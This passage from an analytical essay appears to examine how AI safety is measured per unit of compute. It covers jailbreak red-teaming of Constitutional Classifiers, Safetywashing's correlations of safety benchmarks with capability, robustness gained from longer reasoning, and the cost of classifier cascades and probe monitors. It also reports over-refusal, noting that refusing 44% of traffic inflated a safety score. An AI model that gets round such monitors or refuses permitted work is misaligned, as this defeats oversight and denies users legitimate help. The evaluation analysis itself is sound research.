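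The definition of a failure also affects the score. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) paid people to look for jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. The testers had ten forbidden questions about weapons. When an answer counted as harmful if it had half the detail an unrestricted model would give, nine of their reports contained harmful answers to more than six questions. When an answer had to match the unrestricted model's detail, no report contained harmful answers to more than five.

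Even with a clear definition, an evaluator has to choose how to count an improvement. Suppose a safeguard cuts the share of attacks that succeed from 1% to 0.1% and adds 3% to the compute. The safety score, meaning the share of attacks that fail, rises by only 0.9 points, from 99% to 99.9%, though successful attacks have become ten times as rare. The table compares this safeguard with one that adds the same amount of compute and cuts the share of successful attacks on a weaker model from 10% to 5%.

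| Measure | From 10% to 5% | From 1% to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained per 1% of added compute | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Reduction in failures | 2-fold | 10-fold |
| Failures prevented in 1,000 attacks | 50 | 9 |
| Average attempts an attacker needs | 10, then 20 | 100, then 1,000 |
| Chance that 100 attacks all fail | 0.003%, then 0.6% | 37%, then 90% |

As with nines of reliability, the right scale depends on the user. If each failure does a fixed amount of harm, as an insulting reply might, the numerator should be the number of failures prevented, and the weaker model's safeguard is the better choice. If a single successful attack could be disastrous, the chance that every attack fails matters more, and the other safeguard is far better.

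Gan's model has the same ambiguity. It estimates how much the risk of catastrophe falls if customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during a period of very rapid AI progress, so that the lab can do more safety research. In one scenario the probability falls from 75% to 51%, and in another from 25% to 14%. The reduction per 1% of services is 2.1 percentage points in the riskier scenario and 1.0 in the other. But the cumulative hazard, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of catastrophe, falls by about 48% in both. Gan stresses that the numbers come from judgements about risk and are not estimates of real probabilities.

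Refusing everything is the easiest way to raise a safety score. A system that rejects every request never gives a harmful answer, and it saves compute because it doesn't need to run the model. Sharma and colleagues' prototype did this in part, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. An evaluation that reports only safety and compute would miss these refusals, which would have made the prototype impractical to deploy.

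Attacks also change after a test ends. Testers spent more than 3,000 hours on the prototype without finding a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. When Anthropic later tested a system of the same design, people found four jailbreaks that worked on every target question, after an average of 27 hours of effort. The later system refused far fewer requests, so better attacks explain at most part of the difference, and measuring that part would require running the new attacks on the prototype.

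### *Safetywashing* and the influence of scale

If larger models score higher on a safety test only because they are more capable, a developer can present general capability gains as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often this might happen. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the models differ most, to give each model a single capability score. This score captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then calculated each safety benchmark's rank correlation with capability and, for the 21 models whose training compute they could find or estimate, with compute. The table shows a selection of these correlations, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

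| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that a judge model prefers | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 | −0.15 |
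| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's view | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.88 | −0.91 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability. On others, such as sycophancy and hazardous knowledge, more capable models did worse.

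The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. It can be split into a calibration error, which shows whether answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and a remainder that shrinks as accuracy rises. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20. Someone comparing models by Brier score would mostly be comparing their accuracy, even if they wanted to know which model's stated confidence was more reliable.

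An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions because it knows more is still more truthful, and its users benefit. Ren and colleagues object to calling such gains safety progress when they would have come anyway, and they acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good. The sample has only 26 models, so a correlation weaker than about 0.39 in either direction could plausibly be due to chance, including the −0.31 for jailbreaks. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may differ for later reasoning models.

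When safety score and compute both depend on scale, their ratio mostly reflects the model's size. Suppose a safety score grows with training compute as S = aK^b. The ratio is then aK^(b − 1), which depends only on compute. The invented figures below follow this curve with b = 0.088, so a hundredfold rise in compute raises the score by half.

| Training compute | Safety score | Score per unit of compute |
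|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40 |
| 10 | 49% | 4.9 |
| 100 | 60% | 0.6 |

The smallest model has the best ratio by far, and would still have it if all three models scored the same. If b were 1, the ratio would be the same for every model. In both cases, the ratio doesn't help identify a developer that has done something special for safety. Comparing each model with others of the same scale is more useful. If a fourth model used 10 units of compute and scored 55%, it would be 6 points above the score expected at that scale. Those 6 points could come from safety work, better training data, or luck.

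### Robustness bought with longer reasoning

Compute used while a model answers is easier to study than training compute, because an evaluator can vary it without changing the model. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning would help OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks. They gave the models no special training against the attacks. They cite *Safetywashing* for a negative correlation between training compute and resistance to jailbreaks, but the three relevant correlations lie between −0.09 and −0.23 and are too weak to distinguish from zero.

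On tasks with unambiguous rules, such as arithmetic problems with one right answer, the share of successful attacks usually fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. But an automated attacker that could keep rewording its requests for harmful information succeeded within a few attempts at every level of compute. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grading, because the attacker often found a version of the question that the model's policy allowed it to answer. If they are right, the numerator reflected a disagreement about which answers the rules allowed.

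The researchers also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The testers collected 20 successful prompts at each level and then tried each prompt at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | Average attempts per success | Change from the level below | Prompts from other levels that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | – | 36% |
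| 2 | 16.8 | +5.8 | 30% |
| 3 | 15.6 | −1.2 | 21% |
| 4 | 15.9 | +0.3 | 20% |
| 5 | 22.6 | +6.7 | 19% |

The gain from one more level therefore depends heavily on where the evaluator starts, though much of this variation is probably noise. With 20 successes, an average of 16 attempts per success has a standard error of about 3.6 if the attempts are independent, which could easily account for the differences between levels 2, 3 and 4. The levels are also only settings, so an evaluator would need the number of tokens or operations used at each one to calculate robustness per unit of compute.

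The cost of longer reasoning is also hard to divide between safety and capability, because longer reasoning improves ordinary answers as well as robustness. A developer that already pays for it to get better answers gets the added robustness at no extra cost, while one that would buy it only for safety should count the whole cost.

Other studies suggest that the effect of extra compute on safety depends on the model and the conditions. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that inference compute adds more robustness to models that are already robust. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) finds gains in small open models too, but more compute consistently made the models less robust when their intermediate reasoning was exposed. *SafeDepth* (2026) studies models that skip some of their layers to save computation. Restoring one skipped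 layer reduced the number of unsafe answers for some layers and increased it for others, so the same amount of added compute can give a positive or a negative ratio.

### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

Sharma and colleagues give the figures needed for the incremental ratio. Their safeguard adds two models, called classifiers, one to check what the user asks and one to check what the main model writes. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. After the prototype, the researchers built a version that needed less compute, designed to block questions about chemical weapons, and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without it.

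| Measure | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts that succeeded | 86% | under 5% |
| Extra refusals on ordinary traffic | – | 0.38 points |
| Extra inference compute | – | 23.7% |

The classifiers stopped at least 81 more attacks per 100, or about 3.4 percentage points per 1% of added compute. But there were only 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the number depends on which subjects the classifiers cover. With a different constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

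*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems. The last-generation system uses the two-classifier design. The exchange classifier reads the question and answer together. The two-stage cascade screens every exchange with a small classifier and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The production system replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the main model has already produced. A serious vulnerability here means an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The intervals are calculated from the published counts.

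| System | Relative compute | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per million test queries (95% interval) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 19 (10 to 32) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 9 (1 to 32) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 9 (3 to 21) | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5 (0.1 to 28) | 0.050% |

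The fall in compute is large and well measured, but the improvement in robustness is much less certain. If the last-generation and production systems were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a split at least as favourable to the production system about 15% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. However, they also changed the questions and the payments to testers during the testing.

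The production system looks about 106 times as good as the last generation when the number of queries per vulnerability is divided by compute. On a log scale, 72% of that gain comes from lower compute and 28% from the drop in vulnerabilities, and that drop is based on a single discovery. The ratio also doesn't measure safety gained per unit of compute, because the comparison doesn't include a system without a safeguard.

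Wrongful refusals should be reported separately. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the production system's wrongful refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in Sharma and colleagues' paper, but the last-generation system in their own comparison had a rate of only 0.073%. The production system refused more ordinary traffic than the cascade, so both belong on the Pareto frontier. The exchange classifier is worse than the cascade on all three measures.

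The cost of a cascade depends on how much traffic looks suspicious. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂ and a share e of exchanges reaches the second, then

cost = c₁ + e × c₂.

In the two-stage cascade, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one and passes on about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier's compute per exchange, c₂, is set to 1, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 per exchange, 77% of it in the first stage. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, for a total of about 0.055. This is about an eighth of the cascade's total, which matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. On a day when every exchange looked suspicious to the probe, the total would rise to 1, about 18 times as much. A figure for safety per unit of compute measured on ordinary traffic would then be 18 times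 too high, even if the safeguard worked just as well.

### A study that could support a safety ratio

An adequate study would test one model with and without the safeguard, at several levels of compute. It would also test the model with extra reasoning but no safeguard, to check whether the same compute would have helped anyway. The evaluators would track harmful answers, wrongful refusals and ordinary ability. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) measures ordinary ability separately from safety, with one score for correct answers and another for safe ones.

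Half of the attacks should be new. Outside evaluators who know how the safeguard works should write them after the developer has finished it. They should also grade them, because the developer gains from a good result and may have tuned the safeguard to its own tests. All the numbers below are invented.

| Condition | Compute | Harmful answers, known attacks | Harmful answers, new attacks | Ordinary requests refused | Task score |
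|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 100 | 8.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 70% |
| Extra reasoning only | 110 | 6.0% | 7.0% | 1.0% | 72% |
| Small monitor | 102 | 2.0% | 6.0% | 1.2% | 70% |
| Large monitor | 110 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 70% |
| Large monitor, two checks | 130 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 3.0% | 69% |

On known attacks, the small monitor reduces harmful answers by 3 points for each 1% of added compute, four times the large monitor's reduction. On new attacks, the small monitor's ratio halves to 1.5, while the large monitor's rises slightly to 0.8. Extra reasoning accounts for 2 of the 8 points that the large monitor gains, so a developer choosing between the large monitor and extra reasoning at the same compute should credit the monitor with only 6.

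The small monitor still has the better ratio, but wrongful refusals cost money too, in addition to compute. Suppose serving a million requests without a safeguard costs $10,000, 100 of those requests are serious attacks of the new kind, and each wrongful refusal costs the developer $0.50 in lost business.

| Safeguard | Harmful answers prevented | Added compute | Cost of added refusals | Compute cost per harmful answer prevented | Total cost per harmful answer prevented |
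|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small monitor | 3 | $200 | $1,000 | $67 | $400 |
| Large monitor | 8 | $1,000 | $1,500 | $125 | $313 |
| Large monitor, two checks | 8.1 | $3,000 | $10,000 | $370 | $1,605 |

Including refusals reverses the ranking of the two single-check monitors. The average for two checks also obscures how little the second one adds, which is another 0.1 harmful answers prevented for $10,500, or $105,000 per harmful answer. That would be far too much to spend on preventing a rude reply, but it might be a low price for preventing help with a weapon.

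The study would need many attacks to support that last figure. With 10,000 new attacks per condition, the evaluators would see about 100 harmful answers with one check and 90 with two, a gap that chance could easily produce. Detecting it reliably would take about 150,000 independent attacks per condition, although running the same attacks under both conditions could reduce the number. Attempts by one person aren't independent, because someone who finds a weakness will use it again. The evaluators should therefore recruit many attackers and resample by attacker rather than by attempt when they calculate the confidence interval.
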